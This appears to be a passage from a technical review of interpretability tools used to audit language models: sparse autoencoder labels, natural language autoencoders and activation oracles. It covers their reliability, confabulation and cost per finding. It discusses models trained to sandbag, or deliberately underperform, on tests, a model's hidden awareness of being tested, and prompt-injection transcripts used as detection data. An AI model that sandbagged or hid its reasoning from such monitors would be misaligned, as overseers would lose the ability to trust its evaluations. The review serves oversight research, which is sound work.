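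In another version, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength from the rest. If a feature simply marked a concept as present, strong and weak examples would look alike and the judge would have to guess. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, found a weak passage among four of the strongest ones 51 percent of the time, but it found a strong passage among weak ones only about 13 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. One explanation is that the strongest examples resemble each other, while the weak ones are too mixed for any one to stand out.

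A feature label based on the passages that activate it most strongly describes the most coherent part of the feature's range. If a feature labeled "deception" is active at a tenth of its maximum strength, the auditor should read other passages that activate it at about that strength before concluding that the model is deceiving anyone.

### What a label's score measures

Researchers score labels by how well a judge who has only the label can predict the feature's behavior. Paulo and Belrose describe four main versions:

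| Method | What the judge predicts from the label |
|---|---|
| Simulation | How strong the feature is at a particular token |
| Detection | Whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage |
| Fuzzing | Whether the feature is active on a highlighted token |
| Intervention | How changing the feature will affect the model's output |

Across the 105 features, fuzzing scores correlated at 0.77 with the human results on the intruder test, while detection scores correlated at only 0.48. Simulation gives more detail but needs a large judge model and a lot of computation.

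Simulation, detection and fuzzing can't distinguish a label that captures what a feature responds to from one that captures something correlated with it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces this warning to the OpenAI researchers who first automated neuron labeling, and adds that a label with a good score may fail when the data change. Suppose most apologies in the texts used for labeling come from customer service emails. The labels "apology" and "customer service" would then score about equally well, but only one would still fit when an auditor used the SAE on a programming assistant.

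If labels captured everything that matters about the features, the model would run almost as well with its real feature strengths replaced by strengths predicted from the labels. Paulo and Belrose tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results. A label can still be a useful lead without accounting for everything a feature does.

### Suspicious features in an ordinary model

Even a reasonable label can mislead an auditor who looks through a list for anything suspicious. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trained some models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, and a blue team tried to tell them apart from ordinary models. The blue team didn't use SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, researchers who knew the answers applied public SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B to Cedar and Oak, two sandbagging models built on that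 model.

On the tests, the most active features in Cedar and Oak included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal. Such features were less common in the original Llama, where more of the top features concerned topics such as step-by-step mathematics. SAEs seemed to succeed in showing this difference, but they also gave a potentially misleading result for the original Llama. Its most active feature on the same tests was labelled "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although Llama had not explicitly refused anything. The feature wasn't among Llama's top 20 in ordinary chats, and the researchers acknowledge that the blue team might have taken it as evidence of sandbagging.

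Another feature, for acknowledging that information may be incorrect, was more active in Cedar on tests than in ordinary chats, but it wasn't among the most active features, so an auditor reading only the top of the list would have missed it. It was also unusually weak in Cedar's ordinary chats, and it stood out from the original Llama only after the researchers corrected for this. The blue team couldn't have made that comparison because it had no access to the original model. The feature's strength was also only weakly related to how much Cedar was sandbagging. The researchers remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

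Some arithmetic shows how easily a search like this produces false positives. Suppose 2 percent of the labels in an honest model sound suspicious, and an auditor reads the top 100. If the labels are independent, the chance of finding at least one suspicious label is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Finding such a label is therefore almost no evidence of misconduct. It would be stronger evidence if the auditor had decided beforehand which labels would count and run the same search on several honest models to see how often those labels turn up.

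### Which of an NLA's claims hold up

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation in NLAs by looking at claims about the input text, since these can be checked against the text itself. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each description, then judge whether each claim was true and how specific it was. They found Haiku's judgments generally reliable, though it made some mistakes.

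Claims about the theme of a text were correct more often than claims about particular names, quotations and other details. For a passage from Korean history, a description might correctly identify the subject as records of the Joseon dynasty. But one description also claimed that the passage referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source the passage did not mention. Most false claims were similarly related to the text.

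The most reliable claims are often the least useful for discovery, because they describe the theme of a passage, which an auditor can see by reading it. More specific claims could reveal something new, but they are also the most likely to be false.

Repetition helps separate true claims from false ones. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. But the repetitions aren't independent confirmations, because neighboring activations share much of their content and the same verbalizer produces every description, so it could repeat the same mistake.

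The reconstructor offers another check. Let h be the activation, z the description, and z₋c the same description without claim c. The effect of deleting the claim is

Δ(c) = ‖h − R(z₋c)‖² − ‖h − R(z)‖²

A large positive value means the reconstructor needed the claim to rebuild the activation. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. But results for a single text were so noisy that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider deletion only a weak test of any one claim.

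The rate of false claims stayed about flat during training, possibly because a related false claim does little harm to the reconstruction. For example, the name of the wrong Korean chronicle still points the reconstructor toward Korean history, which may be nearly as useful as the right name.

All of these results concern claims about the text. Nobody can look up whether a model was "considering how a grader would see the script", so the error rate for claims about a model's reasoning is unknown.

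### Paying the verbalizer to be accurate

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by rewarding accuracy directly. After 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, they trained their Qwen3-8B NLA for another 50 with an additional reward. Claude Opus 4.8 read the text up to the token in question, along with four continuations, and gave each description a score, s, from 1 to 9. The reward then changed by

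0.0213 × (s − 5) / 4

A score of 9 adds 0.0213, a score of 5 adds nothing, and a score of 1 subtracts 0.0213. These small amounts accounted for about half of the variation in the reward.

The descriptions became substantially more accurate about the text. But when the researchers used the same kind of reward throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. In one example, the text announced a Korean language program's event, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola. The NLA trained with the accuracy reward described a "likely university setting", which is correct but much less specific. The NLA became vague even though the judge was instructed to give almost no credit for vague statements. Limiting the reward to the last 50 steps mostly prevented this, and the vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

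The one clear drawback of the short version was that the NLA became worse at naming concepts that had been added to the activations. The researchers don't explain why. The new reward may teach the verbalizer to avoid claims that the text doesn't support, and an added concept has no basis in the text. That would be a serious problem for open-ended discovery, because an auditor is looking for content that is in the activation but not in the text. However, the NLA did not get meaningfully worse at finding the secret words of Taboo models, which also aren't in the text.

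The reward also doesn't cover the claims that most need checking, such as those about the model's inner state, because Opus had instructions to ignore anything it couldn't verify. Claims about reasoning might become more accurate as quotations do, but this experiment doesn't test this.

### An oracle's invented reasons

A question put to an oracle gives it material for a false answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a reply to a request for help with bypassing electronic locks. The oracle produced an unrelated theory about brand names, in which users choose "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable. This answer is strange enough to notice, but a false answer about ethical concern would be harder to catch because the auditor's own question may have suggested it.

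The same researchers suspect that training on a single narrow set of questions worsened both these inventions and the 10 percent shifts in score when they reworded a question. An auditor can at least ask the same question in several ways, including one that suggests the opposite answer, and distrust any answer that changes with the wording.

Bauer and colleagues built AObench, released in June 2026, to measure such faults. Its eleven tests check, among other things, whether an oracle invents details, gives vague answers or confuses one subject with another. One test checks whether the oracle's answers differ for identical tokens from different contexts, as they should if it reads more than the tokens themselves. The overall score is adjusted so that 0 represents chance performance.

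The improved oracle scored 0.435, compared with 0.244 for the original recipe. Adding the new training questions about the target model's reasoning alone raised the original score to 0.310. Reading several layers, training on text the target model had written, and doubling the strength of the inserted activation also helped.

Specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large relative gain but still a low score. The new questions initially worsened the hallucination score, probably because more specific answers contain more claims that can be false, but it then improved steadily from 68.8 to 84.6 percent. That score averages four tests, including one that asks the oracle to predict a hidden number and one that asks it to notice missing information, so it isn't the percentage of the oracle's claims that are true.

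Bauer and colleagues report that their oracles still hallucinate often, and that the language models they used as judges are unreliable on open-ended answers. They tried reinforcement learning that rewarded specific and useful answers, but results improved on some tests and worsened on others. The main obstacle was that the judge couldn't reliably tell good answers from bad ones.

One precaution that needs no further training is to ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in the answers, and keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On the Taboo models, a single answer was right 46.6 percent of the time. The filter kept answers for 19.4 percent of the cases, and 94.3 percent of those were right. In 100 cases, the auditor would get about 19 leads, about 18 of them correct, but would lose roughly 28 correct answers that a single attempt would have given.

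Agreement shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can be false. For example, the oracles that kept answering 10 or 12 to different arithmetic problems might have passed the same filter.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld raise a more basic objection to NLAs. They argue that successful reconstruction shows a description contains enough information to find the activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does.

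An NLA might describe an activation as one that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second characterizes its role. The reconstructor may need only the first part, in which case deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector. A false explanation would therefore score as well as a true one if both produced the same vector.

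They read the deletion experiment the same way. If the reconstructor were sensitive to truth, they argue, a false claim's score shouldn't depend on whether the claim is related to the text. It does, which suggests that the score depends on how close a claim brings the reconstruction to the activation. True claims score better because they usually bring it closest.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a draft from the same month, tested a version of this argument on one publicly released NLA. It used the reconstructor as the judge because, unlike a human reader, the reconstructor could compare each description with the real activation. The reconstructor ranked the right description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2 percent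 of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is not clearly better than guessing.

A private code between the verbalizer and reconstructor doesn't seem to be the cause, since having another model reword the descriptions made little difference. The test assumes that the original description is true, but specific claims are often false. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which would push the result toward 50 percent. The test also covers only claims that can be checked against the conversation, so it can't show whether claims about the model's reasoning are true.

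The draft attributes the result to the training objective, which compares each reconstruction with one activation and never asks a description to rule out a false alternative. It suggests adding a term that does. A typical loss of this kind is

max(0, γ − s(true) + s(false))

where s is the judge's score and γ is the lead that the true description should have. If γ is 0.1 and the scores are 0.82 and 0.80, the loss is 0.08, and it reaches zero once the true description leads by 0.1. The difficulty is that someone has to know which description is true. That is easy for a claim about the text and may be impossible for a claim about the model's intentions.

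### What a defender can answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLAs for themes and checking hypotheses by other means, and they never claimed that reconstruction guarantees a correct explanation. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that every case study in the NLA paper has some independent support. An SAE's training doesn't reward correct labels either, and the usual label scores can't distinguish causes from correlates. The objection is therefore a good reason to check NLA descriptions, but not to trust feature labels more.

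For discovery, a description that identifies the right content may also be enough, even without a correct account of what the activation is doing. When an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian, the word "Russian" in the description was enough to lead the researchers to the faulty training data.

Šekrst and Geld reply that independent checks are least available for the behavior auditors worry about most. Their main example is a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Nobody can observe this directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect it. They steered Opus 4.6 toward or away from a representation of being tested, and the NLA's mentions of testing rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to seem more realistic, mentions fell or stayed the same, although several of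 the differences were within the noise.

These results are good evidence that the NLA detects some difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this difference could be the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested, since these changes would affect both in the same way. This seems right, but researchers could help separate the two explanations by using prompts that are obviously artificial but aren't tests, such as a user's request to continue a contrived story. If the NLA's output mentioned testing just as often for these prompts, the belief would be the less likely explanation.

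Šekrst and Geld propose putting claims about the text and claims about reasoning in separate fields, so that readers can see which ones the reconstruction score supports. They also propose that auditors publish the rate of false claims about the text as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims about reasoning. The error rate for claims about reasoning could be lower, but a known rate is a better starting point for judging those claims than how fluently they are written.

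### Checking a description against SAE features

Researchers can use one method to check another. In the case of the rigged tool, the NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had relied on its own earlier answer, 491, instead of the tool's 492, and the attribution graph built from SAE features supported this.

Some descriptions also contained a more alarming lead, referring to deception and to awareness that something was incorrect. A hidden system prompt had told the model that the user couldn't see the tool's output and that it should report results accurately, so an auditor could easily have concluded that the model planned to deceive the user. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that these references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, not before. They concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive the user.

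The graph is good evidence for the part about arithmetic. A feature for numbers ending in 91 has a precise meaning that an auditor can test on other sums, and the NLA's wording didn't affect how the graph was calculated. The graph doesn't confirm the part about deception, for which the researchers had only the timing of the descriptions as evidence. SAE features tend to be broader than NLA claims, so agreement between the two often supports the theme of a description without checking its details.

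A graph is an estimate of what influenced the answer, and an intervention can test it. Šekrst and Geld give an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An equivalent test for the rigged tool would suppress the feature for 91 and check whether the model then reports 492.

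### Steering with an edited description

An NLA allows a similar intervention without an SAE, as in the edits to the rabbit couplet. If z is the original description and z′ the edited one, the steering direction and the changed activation are:

d = R(z′) − R(z)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · d/‖d‖

Here α sets the strength of the change relative to the length of the activation, h. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the reconstruction score doesn't support that claim, and Šekrst and Geld would mark it as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, the auditor can add the direction to the model's activation and see whether the behavior changes as the claim predicts.

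In the rhyme test, where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, steering worked about half the time. Even at strengths that eliminated "rabbit" (an α of 0.5 or more), fewer than 80 percent of the lines ended with "mouse" or "house", because some of the text began to break down. Almost any large disturbance might remove a rhyme, so the appearance of the new ending is better evidence than the loss of the old one.

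The experiment that changed "reward" to "penalty" used a random direction as a control, which had less effect than the edit. The researchers averaged the steering directions from five descriptions of one token, the closing bracket of the tag around the reward rule, and repeated the process ten times. The model still answered with a number every time. But Šekrst and Geld argue that the result shows only that the activation affects the choice. The activation could represent a belief about rewards, the task's instructions, or a tendency toward certain answers.

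A failed steering test is harder to interpret than a successful one. The description might be wrong, but the plan it describes could also matter more at another layer, extend over several tokens, or get lost in an imperfect reconstruction. Suppose steering works for half of true leads and 10 percent of false ones, and an auditor gives a lead a 30 percent chance of being true. A success raises that chance to about 68 percent, while a failure lowers it only to about 19 percent. Because the test misses half of true leads, the auditor should try another layer or method before dropping the lead.

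## Labor and compute per finding

Checking leads takes time, and a check that misses half of the true ones raises the cost of each confirmed finding. Building a tool and reading its output also cost money. SAEs and decoders incur these costs at different stages, so which is cheaper depends partly on how much an auditor will use the tool.

### A formula for the cost of a finding

Let S be the cost of setting up a tool, including training and any labeling done in advance. Let N be the number of confirmed findings the tool yields before it becomes obsolete, for example because the developer has trained a new model. If reading and checking one lead costs r, and a share p of the leads hold up, the average cost of a confirmed finding is

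C = S/N + r/p

Suppose tool A costs $6,000 to set up and $20 per lead to read and check. Tool B costs $1,000 to set up but $45 per lead, because someone has to work out what each lead means. If a quarter of the leads from each tool hold up, the checking cost per lead that holds up (r/p) is $80 for tool A and $180 for tool B.

| Confirmed findings over the tool's life | Cost per finding, tool A | Cost per finding, tool B |
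|---|---|---|
| 10 | $680 | $280 |
| 50 | $200 | $200 |
| 200 | $110 | $185 |

Tool B is cheaper for an auditor who expects ten findings, and tool A is cheaper for one who expects 200. But this comparison is very sensitive to p. If only 10 percent of tool A's leads held up, r/p would rise to $200, and tool A would cost more than tool B for any number of findings.

The formula doesn't account for what a tool misses. A tool that reports only obvious quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, could require very little labor and compute per finding and still be useless for explaining those quirks. An auditor should also count leads from models that turn out to have nothing wrong with them, since someone has to check those too.

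Success rates give a rough idea of r/p, the labor and compute used per success. On the Haiku organism, agents without training data succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of audits with an NLA and less than 3 percent without one. If every run used the same resources, each success would take about eight runs' worth with the NLA and more than 33 without it. This estimate leaves out the resources needed to train the NLA and to tell correct reports from wrong ones.

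### Training the tools

Oracles are cheap to train. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 to train an oracle for Qwen3-8B and 12 hours for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.3 70B took 90 GPU-hours on the H200. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the Qwen oracle cost $30 and the Llama one $270. The million training examples contain 65 million tokens in total. These times and costs cover one training run per model, but the researchers also tried six learning rates on Gemma.

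The compute needed to train an SAE depends mainly on the size of its dictionary and the amount of training text. For example, an SAE might have a dictionary of 65,536 features and be trained on activations of 4,096 numbers from the middle layer of a model with 8 billion parameters. For each token, running the first half of the model takes about 8 billion arithmetic operations, and updating the SAE takes about 3.2 billion. Training on a billion tokens would therefore take about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about eight hours on a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

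This figure is estimated rather than reported, and a developer might use far more text. The same calculation with the 136 billion tokens OpenAI used for its GPT-4o SAE gives more than 1,000 GPU-hours, before accounting for the larger dictionary and model. Still, training a modest SAE seems to take about as much compute as training an oracle for the same small model.

An NLA should take considerably more compute to train, because reinforcement learning requires several descriptions of every activation. If the verbalizer writes eight descriptions of 130 tokens each, a million activations would require generating about a billion tokens, or 16 times the size of the oracle's whole training set. Each further improvement also takes more steps, because FVE grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. If ten times as many steps raise FVE by 0.1, the next 0.1 takes ten times as many again.

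Many auditors don't need to train their own tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code, along with trained NLAs for several open models, and SAEs and oracles are also publicly available. HARP, the method that searches stored activations, needs no training at all. For someone who uses a public tool, S is close to zero and only r/p matters. But a public SAE may lack a feature for the concept the auditor needs, as happened with the Haiku organism. A developer who trains a new SAE for every model to avoid this problem spends S each time.

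### Labeling a dictionary

Training an SAE does not label its features. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that labeling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Meta's Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

Much of the difference comes from how researchers test the labels. Simulating a feature token by token used about 24,000 tokens of prompt per test, while asking which of five passages activate it used fewer than 800. These were the prices per million features with GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model:

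| Step | Price per million features, July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Writing a label | $160 |
| Testing it on five passages | $125 |
| Testing it by simulation | $4,700 |

Five passages are too few to judge a label. EleutherAI's full test uses 70, which takes 14 calls of five passages each and costs about $1,750 per million features, 11 times as much as writing the labels. For a dictionary of 65,536 features, the labels cost about $10 and the tests about $115.

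Karvonen and colleagues paid more to label features for Qwen3-8B. They spent roughly $1,000 using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to label 60,000 features and test the labels. About 45,000 labels scored above 80 percent and were kept, at about 2.2 cents each. The two prices aren't directly comparable, since the models and prompts differ, but they suggest that labeling a whole dictionary can cost much more than training a small SAE or an oracle.

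An auditor can also rank the features first and label only the top 100, instead of labeling everything in advance. At the same rate, this would cost less than $2. It moves the cost of labeling from S to r, which makes sense for an auditor who expects to use the SAE only a few times. A full set of labels is more useful to a group that will search the same dictionary for years, or that wants to search by keyword.

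Labels also take little labor and compute to produce, partly because many of them are bad. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) read the top-activating examples of 200 random features from a public SAE for Google's Gemma 3 27B. They could see no coherent pattern in 155 of them. Of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate label on Neuronpedia, or 11.5 percent of the full sample. The check covered only one layer of one model, but it shows why low effort per label can be misleading. An auditor who follows the bad labels later spends time on false leads.

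### Running a tool on a transcript

Once it has an activation, an SAE is extremely cheap to run. To calculate the strength of each feature, the encoder multiplies 4,096 pairs of numbers and adds up the results. For 65,536 features, that takes

2 × 65,536 × 4,096 ≈ 5.4 × 10⁸ operations

A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for every token it writes. A description of 500 tokens from a verbalizer with 8 billion parameters therefore takes

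2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 500 = 8 × 10¹² operations

which is about 15,000 times as many. In practice, descriptions can be shorter than this. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, the verbalizers released for open models write 130 tokens on average and never more than 150. This lowers the ratio to about 3,900.

Both tools also need the target model to process the text, which takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, or 30 times as many as the encoder. When this is included for both tools, the NLA uses about 130 times as much compute per token as the SAE. Comparing only the tools themselves would greatly exaggerate the difference.

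An oracle falls somewhere in between because it can read many activations at once. Suppose an auditor splits a transcript of 1,000 tokens into stretches of 50 and asks one question about each, with another 50 tokens for the question and answer. The approximate totals for a model with 8 billion parameters are:

| Step | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Running the target model | 16 |
| SAE encoder on every token | 0.5 |
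| Oracle, one question per 50 tokens | 32 |
| NLA on 5 percent of tokens | 104 |
| NLA on every token | 2,080 |

A GPU at the speed assumed earlier could do even the last of these in about five seconds, although generating text one token at a time is usually much slower. The compute is manageable for a single transcript but becomes a problem when monitoring a model's conversations as they happen, which is why the token selection study calls describing every token impractical for that purpose.

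The amount of output becomes a problem much sooner. Describing all 1,000 tokens produces 130,000 tokens of text, about as long as a novel. A transcript of 10,000 tokens, which is ordinary for a coding agent, would produce about a million words. SAEs have a similar problem. Those trained by Karvonen and colleagues have about 80 active features per token, so 1,000 tokens yield 80,000 entries. Many entries repeat, and a program can rank them before anyone reads a label. Written descriptions are harder to rank, though a language model can search or summarize them with additional compute.

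### The work left for people and agents

With a decoder, most of the work is choosing the tokens, the layer and (for an oracle) the question. These choices interact. When Karvonen and colleagues read activations from three-quarters of the way through a model instead of halfway, their oracles did worse on all three tests with hidden secrets. On ordinary classification questions, such as whether a headline is about China, the two depths worked about equally well. An auditor who first tried the oracle on classification questions would therefore not learn which layer to use to find a secret.

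Trying several settings takes little compute but produces more answers to read. With three layers, two selections of tokens and four wordings of the question, one prompt produces 24 answers, and each extra answer could be a false lead. Using the activations of the whole prompt by default removes the need to choose tokens. Even a good answer can need more processing. The oracle that Karvonen and colleagues trained tended to answer in full sentences when the test required a short phrase, so they had GPT-4.1 extract the phrase.

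With an SAE, the auditor chooses texts and a way to rank the features, then reads labels and examples. The fastest auditor in the 2025 game with the Haiku organism looked through almost 200 features in 90 minutes. That is about 27 seconds per feature, which is enough time to notice a suspicious feature but not to test what it does. A language model can do the first reading instead. In EleutherAI's tests, Llama 3 70B wrote a label in about three seconds on a single workstation GPU, so it could label the top 100 features in about five minutes.

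Labor is hard to estimate from a few audits. In the same game, the two teams with SAEs differed by almost 30 researcher-hours. No team had a decoder, so the game can't be used to compare decoders with SAEs.

With a decoder, researchers don't have to guess what a set of passages has in common, but they do have to check each important claim in its description separately. If an SAE feature takes ten minutes to interpret and a decoder's claim takes none, the decoder saves time only if its claims need less than ten extra minutes of checking. With either tool, checking may take longer than any other step, because running a steering experiment or searching the training data for a cause can take days.

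An auditor could measure the quantities in the formula by logging GPU time, tokens read, minutes spent on each lead, and whether the lead held up. The figures in this section come from different models, years and tasks, so adding them up would not give a reliable estimate of the labor and compute per finding for either tool.

### Reading only some of the tokens

The simplest way to reduce the compute an NLA uses is to describe fewer tokens. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* (September 2026) tested how to choose them. It used the released NLAs for four open models to describe every token in four collections of transcripts, producing 4.7 million descriptions. Two collections contained prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to hijack the model. The other two contained lies and the secret words of Taboo models. A language model judged whether each description was about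 the relevant threat.

The researchers then compared ways of predicting which tokens would have a relevant description. They computed 13 signals from the target model, such as how unlikely a token was under the model's predictions or how much the activation had changed since the previous token. They also trained a simple classifier using only the structure of the chat, including whether a token belonged to the user's message, the reply or the markers between them, and the token's position.

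The classifier usually did best, even though it doesn't require running the model. With a budget of eight descriptions per transcript, 49 percent of the descriptions it selected were relevant, compared with 39 percent for the best pairs of signals and 19 percent for random tokens. These averages leave out Tensor Trust, one of the prompt injection collections, because most descriptions there were relevant anyway.

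An auditor with this classifier could describe just 5 percent of the tokens and still find at least one relevant description in most of the transcripts where describing every token would have found one. The table gives success as a percentage of what describing every token achieves:

| Transcripts | One relevant description, random tokens | One relevant description, chat structure | Three relevant descriptions, chat structure |
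|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections (OpenPromptInjection) | 76.1% | 99.5% | 78.5% |
| Taboo models | 59.4% | 95.8% | 56.8% |
| Prompt injections (Tensor Trust) | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

For the collection of lies, the figure for one relevant description was 81.3 percent, because the evidence there is spread over the whole conversation.

The last column matters because a claim that recurs across several descriptions is more likely to be true. An auditor who reads only 5 percent of the tokens uses 95 percent less compute to write descriptions but often loses that check. The transcripts were also short, with median lengths of 74 to 264 tokens depending on the collection, so 5 percent meant about 4 to 13 descriptions. Nobody knows yet whether the same share would be enough for a long agent transcript.

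The classifier has a more serious limitation for open-ended discovery, because it learned from descriptions that a judge had already marked as relevant to a known threat. An auditor who doesn't know the threat can't produce those marks. Using signals from the model also requires knowing the threat, since the threat determines whether high or low values are useful. A model tends to be confident when it reads a fluent injected instruction but uncertain where it is holding back a secret word, so a rule that favors uncertain tokens would help an auditor find the secret word but make the injected instruction harder to find.

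A signal that ranks tokens well on average can still pick poor ones when only a few tokens can be examined. In seven of the ten model-collection combinations where relevant descriptions were rare, the best single signal's top-ranked token never had a relevant description. This token's activation was often dominated by a few very large values that hardly depend on the text.

An auditor who doesn't know what threat to look for could start with the markers just before the model's reply, where earlier work also found hidden information, and use the rest of the budget on random tokens. This would have worked less well on the lies, where the selected signals ranked those markers below the rest of the input.

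The same study used the released verbalizers on Taboo models, which are fine-tuned copies of the models the verbalizers were trained on. At tokens where the text was identical across all copies of a model, the descriptions named the copy's own secret word 12 to 25 percent of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8 percent of the time. A developer may therefore be able to train one NLA and use it on many fine-tuned versions, which increases N without increasing the setup term S. Oracles can be reused in the same way.

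### Labeling a feature from its direction

Two recent methods use a decoder to label SAE features without collecting top-activating examples. They insert the feature's direction into a language model, much as an oracle receives an activation, and train the model to write the label.

*SAEVerbalizer* inserts a feature's direction at the last four tokens of a fixed prompt that ends with "The target concept is:". The model then writes at most 15 tokens. Labeling a dictionary of 262,144 features would take fewer than 4 million output tokens and wouldn't require processing a collection of text. Meng and colleagues trained the model on existing Neuronpedia labels, after filtering out those that didn't fit the features' examples.

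They tested it on features it hadn't seen and had another model judge whether the new labels agreed with the old ones. On a random sample of features with especially clear labels, the best version agreed 56 percent of the time. Most of the benefit came from the first 1,500 training labels, which were enough to reach 41 percent. Without retraining, it reached 66 percent on a different, smaller SAE for the same layer. This result is the most useful for auditors with limited resources, because they could train a new SAE on the audited model's own data and label its features with little extra labor or compute.

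These percentages are hard to interpret. The judge accepted any label that was broader, narrower or closely associated with the original, which makes agreement easier, but a disagreement may mean that the old label was worse. For one feature that was always strongest on "forever", Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the new label was "forever". The test also left out features without a coherent pattern, which made up most of the sample that Meng and colleagues read by hand.

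In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add a check against the SAE itself. They first train a model on Neuronpedia's labels, then run two rounds of further training. In each round, the model writes six candidate labels for each feature, another language model writes four passages to fit each label, and the researchers measure how strongly the passages activate the feature. They then train the model to prefer the label that scores best over one that sounds plausible but scores lower.

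To test the labels, a language model writes ten sentences from each one. The score is the percentage of sentences that activate the feature to at least half its recorded maximum:

| Source of the label | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 20.3 | 31.2 | 29.7 |
| Neuronpedia's default | 21.0 | 33.9 | 37.6 |
| Neuronpedia, using GPT-5 | 38.9 | 54.5 | 35.3 |
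| Neuronpedia, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 55.7 | 44.4 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1 | 58.4 | 53.6 |

In one case, Neuronpedia's default label referred to web development in general. A sentence written from that label didn't activate the feature at all, so the label would have misled an auditor. The new label named the Dart programming language and some of its standard components, and a sentence written from it activated the feature strongly.

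For the two smaller models, the whole process takes about 9 to 11 hours on a single Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100. Most of that time goes into producing and testing the candidate labels. The 27-billion-parameter model takes about twice as long.

The savings depend on reusing the result of training. For Gemma 2 9B, training used 15,000 of the dictionary's 16,384 features, including 10,000 that already had labels. That left only 1,384 features to label, so an auditor with just that dictionary would save little, though the new labels might be better. He and colleagues also report that generating ten candidates per feature instead of six made the labels better at producing text that activates the feature but worse at describing how the feature affects the model's output. An auditor who wants to know what a feature does may prefer the broader labels made with six candidates.

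An auditor should treat labels from either method as leads. A label generated directly from a direction comes without example passages, so the auditor loses the main advantage of an SAE unless they look up examples for the features that matter. The labeling model may also be unable to describe something that only the audited model has learned, such as the invented study of reward models.

Karvonen and colleagues made 45,000 labels to train an oracle on SAE features. This training barely improved the oracle's performance in audits, and the $1,000 cost of the labels was one reason they didn't take the idea further.
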